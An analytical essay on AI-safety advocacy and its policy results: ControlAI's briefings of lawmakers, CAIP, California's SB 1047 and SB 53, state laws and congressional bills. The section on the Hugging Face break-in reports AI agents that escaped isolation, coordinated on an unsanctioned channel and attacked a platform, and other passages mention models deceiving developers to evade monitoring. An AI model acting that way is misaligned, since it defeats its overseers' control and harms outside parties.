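In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley agree that democratic governments should not act on strong longtermist values. If the loss of all future generations outweighs almost everything else, even a tiny reduction in the risk of that loss could justify enormous sacrifices. A government might cut pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies, or pay researchers large salaries to abandon mildly risky work. Most voters would reject such a policy, and the government could not sustain it.

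They argue that governments should act anyway, based on the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. Agencies estimate how much people will pay to avoid a small chance of death, for example from the extra wages paid for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. The US transport department used $7 million as the bottom of its range for this figure in 2021.

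Shulman and Thornley apply this method to ten years of spending on vaccines, detection of new pathogens, safer laboratories, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, out of a population of less than nine billion.

| Step in the calculation | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cost of the programme over ten years | Under $400 billion |
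| Reduction in the chance of a global catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points |
| An American's chance of dying if one happens | At least 5 in 9 |
| American lives saved, on average | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Part that benefits Americans alive today (about 80%) | $517 billion |

The programme's benefits therefore exceed its cost even without counting foreigners or people not yet born. Several of these assumptions are deliberately unfavourable to the programme. The two consider a 0.5-point reduction more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

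The result depends mainly on the 0.1-point reduction, which is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley use Ord's estimates to calculate a 1.85 per cent chance of a global catastrophe in the next decade, so a reduction of that size would remove only about a twentieth of the risk. The programme would break even at about 0.06 points. But if the true risk were ten times smaller, the programme would have to remove about a third of it to break even, which is much harder to believe. Cremer and Kemp's objection that Ord's numbers make personal judgements look scientific applies here too.

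The case for pandemic spending is more secure because it doesn't depend on Ord's numbers. Covid cost the United States $16 trillion, by one estimate. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which implies a risk of roughly 1 per cent a year. Cutting that risk by a fifth would be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the proposed measures would cost.

Shulman and Thornley also claim that ordinary cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk almost as much as a longtermist one, because governments would take the best precautions first and each precaution makes the next less useful. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered disease starts to spread, and a 10 per cent chance that it then destroys civilisation. The overall risk is 1 per cent. Safer research that halves the chance of an outbreak would cut that risk by half a percentage point. Early detection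 that halves the chance of disaster after an outbreak would do the same on its own, but would cut only a quarter of a point if research were already safer.

Longtermists still have a role. If they persuaded each American to give $5 a year for the sake of the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year, with voters' consent, on refuges where survivors might rebuild.

### When does advice become hidden influence?

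Advice becomes hidden influence when someone deliberately conceals who is behind it, or their aims, from the people it affects. When these are disclosed, officials can seek a second opinion, opponents can answer the argument and voters can object.

The APPG for Future Generations, a British parliamentary group, was fairly open about its funders and strategy. Its *APPG on Future Generations impact report* names its funders, among them the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The group said it was "not a lobby group" because it worked through parliamentarians, but its published strategy included campaigning for policy changes.

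Horizon's record on disclosure is more mixed. It listed its fellows and many of their placements on its website, but Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". A lawmaker who knows that Horizon pays a fellow may not realise that Open Philanthropy has funded Horizon.

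In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, emailed several people a plan for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND explained that the document wasn't final. Private drafts are common, and these readers knew who had written this one, but potential opponents had no chance to respond while staff were forming their views.

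Disclosure does not make a biased adviser impartial, which is why Stretton wanted to keep fellows away from their funders' issues. It also does little good if the responsible politician isn't paying attention, as with the member of Congress whose aide changed the directive. Shulman and Thornley ask for more than openness about money. They argue that longtermists should not recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis in public while pressing officials in private to go further. Voters have reason to fear that people with such ambitious goals would use unaccountable power to impose heavy burdens on them, and advocates who said one thing in public and another in private would confirm that fear.

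## Does briefing lawmakers one at a time work?

An adviser who changes an official's mind in private usually leaves no evidence of it. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, also meets politicians privately, but then asks each one to sign a public statement. Anyone can count the signatures and check what the signatories did next.

### From a cold email to a signature

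ControlAI started writing to British parliamentarians in December 2024, when it knew none of them. Its staff brief anyone who agrees to a meeting, explain why superintelligence might cause human extinction, and ask for a signature. They then encourage signatories to speak publicly and press the issue through debates and amendments. In a description of the group's results, Andrea (2026) says ControlAI aims to meet everyone involved in the democratic process and ask them to act "systematically and repeatedly".

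The fullest figures come from lgonza and a co-author, both members of Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded. They disclosed the connection and let ControlAI comment on their draft. By 5 May 2026, after 16 months and more than 160 meetings, 125 politicians had signed, 93 from Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 from the devolved legislatures. About three staff did this work.

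Of the politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support the campaign, about 48.5 per cent signed afterwards. That is a high rate, but it covers only people who agreed to meet, and they may have been more sympathetic than those who ignored the email. Meetings also don't seem to explain all the signatures. If ControlAI met a different politician each time, 160 meetings at that rate would produce about 80 signatures, and the other 45 or so politicians would have signed by email or before their meeting began. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza and the co-author attribute only five to ten signatures to those emails.

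The statement is milder than the briefing. It reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It then says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. A politician could sign without personally expecting extinction or asking for anything the government had not already promised, though endorsing the claim about security was a bigger step. When the campaign began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on AI and extinction.

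It is unclear how much the signatories care. One sceptic looked up five of the MPs at random and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence. For the other four, the sceptic found either nothing on AI or remarks on subjects such as deepfakes and data centres. Five is a tiny sample, but the sceptic also noted that 33 MPs signed a motion in February 2026 to restrict chatbots, about as many as had signed ControlAI's statement at the time. A few dozen MPs may be willing to sign almost anything critical of AI.

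ControlAI has repeated the method in Canada with one staff member, a former AI safety scientist named Samuel. Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, reports that Samuel had briefed more than 135 Canadian lawmakers by November 2026, nearly a third of the parliament. More than 40 publicly supported the Canadian statement, a lower rate than in Britain, though the statement had been public only since June. Andrea also credits ControlAI's work with bringing about a series of Canadian parliamentary hearings, at which its staff testified.

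### What became of the "kill switch" amendment

Supporters of the British campaign secured two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026, one on extinction risk and one on a possible moratorium. In March they tried to amend a cyber security bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, worked with ControlAI on the amendment, New Clause 12 (NC12), which newspapers called a kill switch. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists eleven co-sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent.

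The clause would have allowed the government to give a minister the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped compromise an important computer system and that the result could be catastrophic. Catastrophic results included large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, and severe, large-scale harm to human life. Data-centre operators would have had to rehearse for a shutdown, and the minister would have had to report any shutdown order to Parliament within seven days.

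ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the clause defines superintelligence and could have been the first law to do so. The clause's wording is looser than a definition. It requires a report every six months on possible causes of an emergency, including AI that can "escape human oversight", and mentions "superintelligent AI" as an example. The shutdown power mattered more and didn't depend on the term.

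MPs considered NC12 on 16 June alongside many other proposals, and Sobel spoke in the debate, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). They did not vote on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records votes on three other amendments, all of which failed. One, for a strategy on foreign technology, had support from several parties and still lost by 255 votes to 77. NC12 had a dozen declared supporters, so it would have had little chance of passing.

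The idea returned in the Lords, where the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed his own amendment, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government rejected it in September, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This objection is strong if the danger is a superintelligence built abroad, but weaker against NC12, which also covered an AI system in a data centre disrupting British hospitals or power supplies.

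Peers kept proposing changes to the bill that autumn. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes one set of amendments, on legal powers for the AI Security Institute, as a response to the July attack by OpenAI's agents. If those amendments pass, the attack will probably have contributed more than any briefing.

Sobel had meanwhile introduced the bill to ban superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). So ControlAI's allies were willing to move from asking for regulation to asking for a ban, which is much more demanding. But the campaign had not changed the law in almost two years, although it had won many public commitments from lawmakers.

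### Was ControlAI faster than other campaigns?

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient. Four of the eight asked parliamentarians for support in a roughly similar way. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the figures they published.

| Campaign | Parliamentarians | Time | Staff working on Parliament | Signatures a year | Per staff member a year |
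|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | About 3 | 94 | 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 45 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 87 | 17–29 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 118 | 6–12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (against net zero policies) | About 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2, informal | 17 | 8–33 |

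ControlAI gathered signatures about twice as fast as Zero Hour, but it had about twice the staff. If Zero Hour had one and a half people working on Parliament, the midpoint of the estimate, each brought in about 30 signatures a year, almost the same as at ControlAI. But ControlAI's total includes 32 devolved politicians, while all of Zero Hour's supporters were at Westminster. Counting only Westminster politicians, ControlAI gained about 70 signatures a year, or 23 per member of staff. That figure is slightly too low, because ControlAI's staff spent some of their time on the devolved legislatures, but the ranking can easily change depending on which politicians are counted.

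ControlAI had a harder start than Zero Hour or the People's Pledge. Zero Hour launched after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, and it had more than 75,000 registered supporters. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, had a wealthy chairman and a sympathetic press, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Few politicians had heard of superintelligence in 2024. An equal rate from that position is a good result, but it does not make ControlAI clearly more efficient.

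The other four campaigns are harder to compare. The Conservative Environment Network took 15 years to recruit more than 130 Conservative MPs, but had only 49 after the party lost the 2024 election. Results UK, a charity, counts more than 375 parliamentarians in the groups it has supported over 40 years. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months during the war in Gaza. Greenpeace collected 223,737 pledges from voters rather than politicians.

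The number of signatures is also a poor measure of what a campaign achieved. The Big Ask got 412 MPs, 64 per cent of the total, to sign an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition that commits them to almost nothing. About 200,000 people also wrote to their representatives. Yet a climate bill appeared in the government's programme 18 months after the campaign's launch, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. ControlAI had signed up about 7 per cent of MPs after nearly 18 months. A government may worry more about a weak promise from most MPs, backed by voters, than about a stronger promise from a small minority.

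### Who meets the ministers?

British governments usually control what the Commons passes, so a campaign that wins over backbenchers still has to persuade ministers. AI companies and their allies have had far more opportunity to do that than ControlAI. In official disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with companies or groups favourable to the industry, while ControlAI had about one.

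Industry had 314 meetings with the department then responsible for technology, about five a week, and outnumbered everyone else by nearly nine to one. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 held by everyone outside the industry combined.

The comparison exaggerates the gap because ControlAI chose to concentrate on backbenchers, whose meetings nobody has to disclose. Ministers also have ordinary reasons to meet companies that might invest in Britain. Although the figures don't show that these meetings changed any decision, they show that ministers heard the industry's case constantly and ControlAI's hardly ever, which helps to explain why 93 supporters at Westminster had so little effect on the government.

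In Washington, industry lobbying has also weakened support that advocates thought they had, so a lawmaker who signs after one briefing may need many more to stay convinced. *In DC a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports that a campaign led by IBM and Meta caused key lawmakers to back off some of their more worried rhetoric by arguing that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict rules would help China. One of the lawmakers it discusses is Ted Lieu, who had said the year before that he was "freaked out" by the most advanced systems.

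### Four hundred meetings, then closure

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) kept up that kind of contact with the US Congress, holding 406 meetings with staff there in less than two years after it opened in June 2023. Its director, Green-Lowe, describes half-hour meetings about once a quarter with most of the people responsible for AI policy in both chambers. CAIP also ran panels on subjects that congressional staff already cared about, such as AI and music, to meet people who would not have come to hear about catastrophe.

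CAIP asked Congress to pass its model bill, which would have required developers of the most advanced AI to pay for independent audits and let a small government office block a system whose audit was inadequate. Congress didn't take it up, but three congressional offices accepted CAIP's changes to smaller draft bills, such as giving a safety office more power or protecting its officials' financial independence. None of the three bills passed. Green-Lowe blames an unusually unproductive Congress, which is plausible because very few bills of any kind became law that session.

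These edits are better evidence of influence than the meetings, but outsiders cannot check them. Green-Lowe declined to name the offices because that would break Washington's confidentiality conventions.

CAIP ran out of money and closed in 2025, although its staff, about six full-time workers on average, had held at least 34 meetings per person per year, compared with about 40 for ControlAI's British team. A former employee later said that CAIP had hired too quickly, put some people in unsuitable jobs, and had internal disagreements about strategy. Funders who worried about AI also preferred research, the employee said, partly because clumsy lobbying can turn one party against the cause, whereas failed research only wastes money. The same employee admitted that nobody really knew how much CAIP had achieved.

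Signatures may have given ControlAI an advantage with donors, who can read a list of 125 names but have to trust a director's word about three confidential edits to a draft bill. Yet changing a bill is closer to changing policy than getting a statement signed, so donors who reward visible results may end up funding the less valuable ones.

### Volunteers in Congress

PauseAI US, which is largely separate from the international group PauseAI, relies on volunteers instead of professional lobbyists. In 2026 it brought supporters to Washington for a conference called PauseCon, trained them, and arranged meetings with congressional offices for at least sixty people. Some also knocked at offices where they had no appointment and left leaflets. The group also held a protest outside the Capitol, which drew little attention from passers-by.

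The volunteers asked for an agreement between the United States and China to halt the most advanced AI development, and for public statements about extinction. Those who met resistance could instead ask for support for a bipartisan bill on testing. Each volunteer could also speak as a voter, which a professional from a think tank usually can't do.

The meetings' effect is unknown. Congressional staff are polite to almost every visitor, so the volunteers could not tell whether anyone had changed their mind. One group expected to meet Representative Veronica Escobar, but she had a vote and could only say hello. The most promising story came from a volunteer who had contacted a representative's office for weeks until it agreed to help.

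By mid-2026, about 40 members of Congress, fairly evenly split between the parties, had publicly discussed human-level AI or the loss of control over it, up from a handful in early 2023. Briefings may have contributed, but so may three years of rapid AI progress. The subject spread much further in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Hindustan Times reports that Representative Ro Khanna called for a federal AI regulator and that House Democrats were considering a special committee.

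Two of the senators who demanded answers from OpenAI that week, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, had published a plan for regulating AI three years earlier. Their response is weak evidence that lawmakers who already understand an issue can act quickly when the public becomes alarmed, but it doesn't show who taught the two senators about AI. Most of their colleagues were apparently hearing from an AI researcher for the first time, so years of meetings with staff had not reached many of the politicians.

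### Should campaigners talk about extinction?

ControlAI's staff say AI policy experts warned them not to mention extinction or superintelligence to politicians, because the ideas sounded too strange, and recommended talking about current problems instead. Some officials agree, like the one who told Nathan and Hyams that even "global catastrophic risk" scared senior leaders. Defenders of this caution add that a small request can succeed. A government might give its AI testing institute more money without accepting any view about human extinction, and the advocates would then have a relationship to build on.

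Those who favour plain speaking reply that officials cannot prepare for a danger nobody has described to them. A minister who hears only about fraud and deepfakes will reasonably write rules about those. They also think it is dishonest to work on a policy because of extinction risk without giving that reason. About ten organisations, many of which privately took catastrophic risk seriously, sent a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific danger, not even cyberattacks. They hoped this would gain them access to officials. One think tank spent two weeks deciding whether to join them, then sent its own submission naming the risks.

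ControlAI's results refute the strongest form of the cautious view, since politicians from several parties listened to a briefing about extinction and many signed afterwards. But the results do not show that plain speaking achieves more than caution. The cautious groups often wanted something other than signatures, such as better safety tests, and nobody has compared the two approaches on the same kind of lawmaker. A politician can also easily endorse a general statement, then refuse to vote for a law that would cost companies billions.

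Campaigners can speak frankly about catastrophe while making modest demands, though the two sides sometimes treat frank language and ambitious demands as inseparable. CAIP warned staff openly about catastrophe but asked for audits and said it was not seeking a pause. ControlAI's first British statement mentioned extinction but asked the government only to keep a promise. PauseAI's volunteers asked for an international halt but kept a smaller bill in reserve. Even Connor Leahy, an AI researcher who spoke at PauseCon and argues for plain warnings, told volunteers to say "multilateral agreement" instead of "treaty", because the Senate has to approve treaties. He also recalled telling a hostile congressional aide that it would obviously be foolish for America to stop alone.

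Being frank about the danger can help campaigners keep lawmakers' trust, even if it persuades few of them. A lawmaker who later discovers that an adviser's modest proposal was really about extinction may feel misled and distrust the next proposal. ControlAI once campaigned against deepfakes, and a critic accused it of exaggerating the problem to slow AI down. A defender of ControlAI denied that the campaign was misleading. The organisation has since concentrated on superintelligence, so lawmakers now know what it wants before they agree to help.

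## Which laws and election results can be traced to this advocacy?

American state laws on frontier AI are the best place to look for the influence of this advocacy, because groups worried about existential risk helped to shape them. Legislatures publish each draft of a bill, whereas private briefings leave little trace. In California, the official papers also name a bill's sponsors, the outside groups that propose it and campaign for it. These records show which campaigners supported a clause, who opposed it and when legislators removed it.

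### The bill California's governor vetoed

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill on the most expensive AI models. According to the California State Senate, the bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Action California and Encode Justice. The Action Fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement.

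The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Examples included mass casualties from a biological weapon and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. Before training a model, the developer would also have needed a way to shut it down.

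*SB 1047* (2024), a June staff analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, opens by quoting an open letter that AI company employees had just published. The letter gave officials a credible description of the danger, but it can't have won over the Senate, which had already passed the bill 32 to 1.

Wiener weakened the bill in August to get it through the Assembly. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote on behalf of the Action Fund, lists the changes. Wiener dropped a planned regulator and the penalty of perjury for false safety certificates, and limited most fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.

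TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* traces changes in the California bill to Anthropic. The company then gave the bill cautious support, though it still disliked a state agency's power to set binding rules for auditors, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). OpenAI remained opposed. Brookings criticised opponents who had claimed that a developer could go to jail for a mistake in safety paperwork.

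Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). He objected that it covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored how people would use them. The first objection was probably not decisive, because a year later he signed a law that also covers only the largest models and puts its main duties on fewer companies. Newsom also wrote in his veto message that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement. The failed bill thus led to an official report, and the campaigners based their next bill on it.

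### What SB 53 gave up

Wiener started again with a bill that hardly anyone opposed. An early version included protections for whistleblowers and plans for a public computing cluster for researchers (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 53*). In July 2025, Wiener added duties for AI companies, using recommendations that the governor's experts had published in June (Encode AI, 2025).

Companies and trade associations then pushed back. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists Wiener's concessions. He dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with the California Legislature's *Senate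 Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | The same number of operations, but the main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments |
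| Safety plan | Must satisfy a legal duty of reasonable care | The developer decides what the plan contains, then must follow it |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Sellers of computing power | Must check customers who buy enough to train a covered model | No such duty |
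| Updating the rules | A state agency revises the thresholds, subject to a new board's approval | Officials recommend new definitions to the legislature |
| Largest fine for a developer | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 has much weaker penalties than SB 1047 would have had. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model could have been fined $100 million for a first violation that caused harm. Under SB 53, the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties. SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general seek damages and court orders.

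SB 53 contains some new ideas. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks they find from models they use only internally. They must also report a model that deceives them to escape their monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. AI safety researchers worried about such behaviour long before most politicians had heard of it, so these clauses look more like the campaigners' work than a general demand for openness would. But the governor's experts had also warned about both dangers, so the clauses cannot be credited to the sponsors alone.

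Campaigners' part in the law as a whole is unusually well documented. The California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists three campaign groups as the bill's source: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Registered supporters included the Future of Life Institute and the Existential Risk Observatory, along with trade unions, parents' groups and Anthropic.

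It is less clear how much the law changed. Wiener's office said in a California State Senate press release that SB 53 would write into law commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily. Anthropic told legislators that it already did most of what the bill required, but that competition might tempt companies to disclose less. If so, the law's main effect is to stop companies from backsliding, an effect that is hard to observe. Some transparency law would probably have passed even without SB 53's sponsors, because the governor had promised action. But he made that promise while vetoing an earlier bill that two of those sponsors had also backed as sponsors.

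### New York and Illinois build on California's law

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed to replace almost the whole text with California's, and that the sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, negotiated some of it back. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, even when they only have good reason to believe one has occurred. Their safety plans must be more detailed, and a new state office oversees them.

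The sponsors lost more than they recovered. The final law left out their proposed ban on releasing unsafe models. It also left out their plan to cover companies based on their computing costs, which would have included Chinese developers with little revenue. Fines fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, as IAPP reports. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors' own announcement, says technology lobbyists and investors spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill.

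Hochul signed New York's AI safety bill on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump issued an order meant to override state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Since she was willing to sign California's text anyway, the best measure of what the sponsors achieved is the difference between the two states' laws, which is real but modest.

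Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which uses the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Unlike the other two laws, it also requires large developers to pay an independent auditor every year to check that they follow their safety plans. The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

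Illinois's audit clause is the best evidence in any of the state laws that campaigners changed the outcome. Illinois could have copied a template without audits, as trade associations urged. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York had dropped a similar clause after months of negotiation. According to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), the Illinois bill was shaped with help from the Secure AI Project, which had seen audits removed from SB 53. The bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0.

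However, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, so the campaigners did not have to defeat the largest AI companies. An OpenAI representative told senators that Illinois, California and New York could together set a national direction. A large company may prefer that to fifty different laws. Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that late amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and Senate Republicans as well as Secure AI.

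The audits are also narrow. Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, pointed out that a company could follow its plan exactly and still release something risky. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights warns that some companies' plans are too vague to audit, because the companies say only that they "may" ask for outside advice.

California enacted two AI laws in September 2026. SB 813 sets rules for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* lists a group called Fathom as the bill's sponsor, AI safety organisations as supporters and trade associations as opponents. The state Senate passed SB 813 by 31 votes to 7 in January, when its title still referred to a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to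 FastDemocracy's *SB 813*. The title no longer mentioned the commission when the bill became law.

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September, the week Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made headlines. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, pointed to that week's warnings in the California State Senate press release *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

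Legislators had finished with the bill by 26 August, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813*, so the warnings may have affected the timing of the signature but not the vote.

### Europe's rules and the fight over state laws

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, since August 2025. Companies must assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most powerful models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Regulators can also consider other signs of systemic risk, such as the number of users, and a scientific panel can alert them to models below the threshold.

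The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no rules for general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute was among the groups that asked for them, and governments were already discussing the subject before ChatGPT appeared. Advocates therefore have a stronger claim to credit for these rules than for most policies of 2023, because they were asking before ChatGPT, the obvious alternative explanation, existed. But ChatGPT then made it very hard to leave general-purpose models out. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy still tried to replace binding rules with codes of conduct, and the final text was a compromise.

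In the United States, campaigners also had to defend the states' right to pass AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. Quartz (2025) reports that a second attempt to limit state regulation failed within five months, and that large technology companies spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025.

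Existential-risk groups opposed the ban, but so did state attorneys general, governors from both parties and children's charities. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who proposed removing it, was worried about children and about musicians in Tennessee. The other opponents would probably have won without the existential-risk groups. Those groups still gained a great deal from the ban's defeat, because it could have blocked the laws they were promoting in California and New York.

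### Congress and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The break-in can't explain the Illinois law, which legislators had passed in May, but it is a serious alternative to advocacy as an explanation for what Congress did next.

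WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes four of the five proposals in the table.

| Proposal | What it would do | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Require audits by organisations that the government licenses, and let the commerce secretary suspend AI development that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four other House members introduced it in July |
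| AI Kill Switch Act | Make developers of advanced AI keep a way to suspend it or shut it down | Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the House on 23 July |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Ban superintelligence permanently | The sponsors announced it on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September |
| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz effort | Have developers test models with government experts; drafts reportedly make companies responsible for reducing harm | The senators were still revising it in September |
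| Anthropic's draft bill | Let the government ask a court to block a dangerous model, and override some state laws | Anthropic shared it with a few congressional offices, and someone leaked it that autumn |

None of the five had become law by the midterm elections in November. Any bills the outgoing Congress does not pass will lapse when the new one meets in January 2027.

The break-in clearly prompted one other proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, whose sponsors cited it when they asked for federal guidelines on tracking and controlling AI agents. Its influence on the other bills is harder to judge. The Frontier Act and the Kill Switch Act appeared in the same month as the break-in, but a bill with a licensing system usually takes longer than that to write. Senator John Thune said in late July that he had been working on his bill "for quite a while", according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers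 call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

Two of the sponsors had changed their position. In 2024 Obernolte called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path", and Lieu said he would need to know what specific harm a law was meant to stop. Obernolte's position had changed only partly, since his bill licenses auditors rather than models. The attack was a concrete example of the kind of harm Lieu had asked about, though two years of briefings and rapid progress in AI may also have influenced both men.

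Advocates can more plausibly take credit for the ideas in these bills than for their timing. SB 1047 included independent audits and a shutdown requirement two years earlier, before any such attack had happened. Lawmakers who wanted to respond quickly in 2026 could choose from proposals that campaigners had already drafted and defended.

Anthropic used the same opening to put forward a draft of its own. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said in a defence reproduced in thezvi, the newsletter of the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, that the company had turned its published ideas into legal language because policymakers wanted to see them in that form. Under the draft, a court could halt a model even if a company used it only internally, and developers would have to report any model that broke out and gained access to outside systems. Cimino argued that the federal rules should replace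 state ones only narrowly, and promised to redraft that part.

Mowshowitz replied that the draft was weaker overall than the Frontier Act. He argued that in an emergency the government should be able to stop a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards. He also complained that the draft copied California's definition of catastrophe, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The Hugging Face attack fell far short of that threshold. This is a stronger objection to SB 53 than to the draft, which has a separate rule for reporting break-outs. Under SB 53, an attack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage is reportable only if the model deceived its developer to get round its controls and materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

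### Election money

The industry's best-known election group is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if it does not coordinate with candidates. It set out to raise $100 million for the 2026 midterms and targeted Alex Bores, the co-sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in New York. Public First, the group on the other side, was founded by two former congressmen, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First's political arm.

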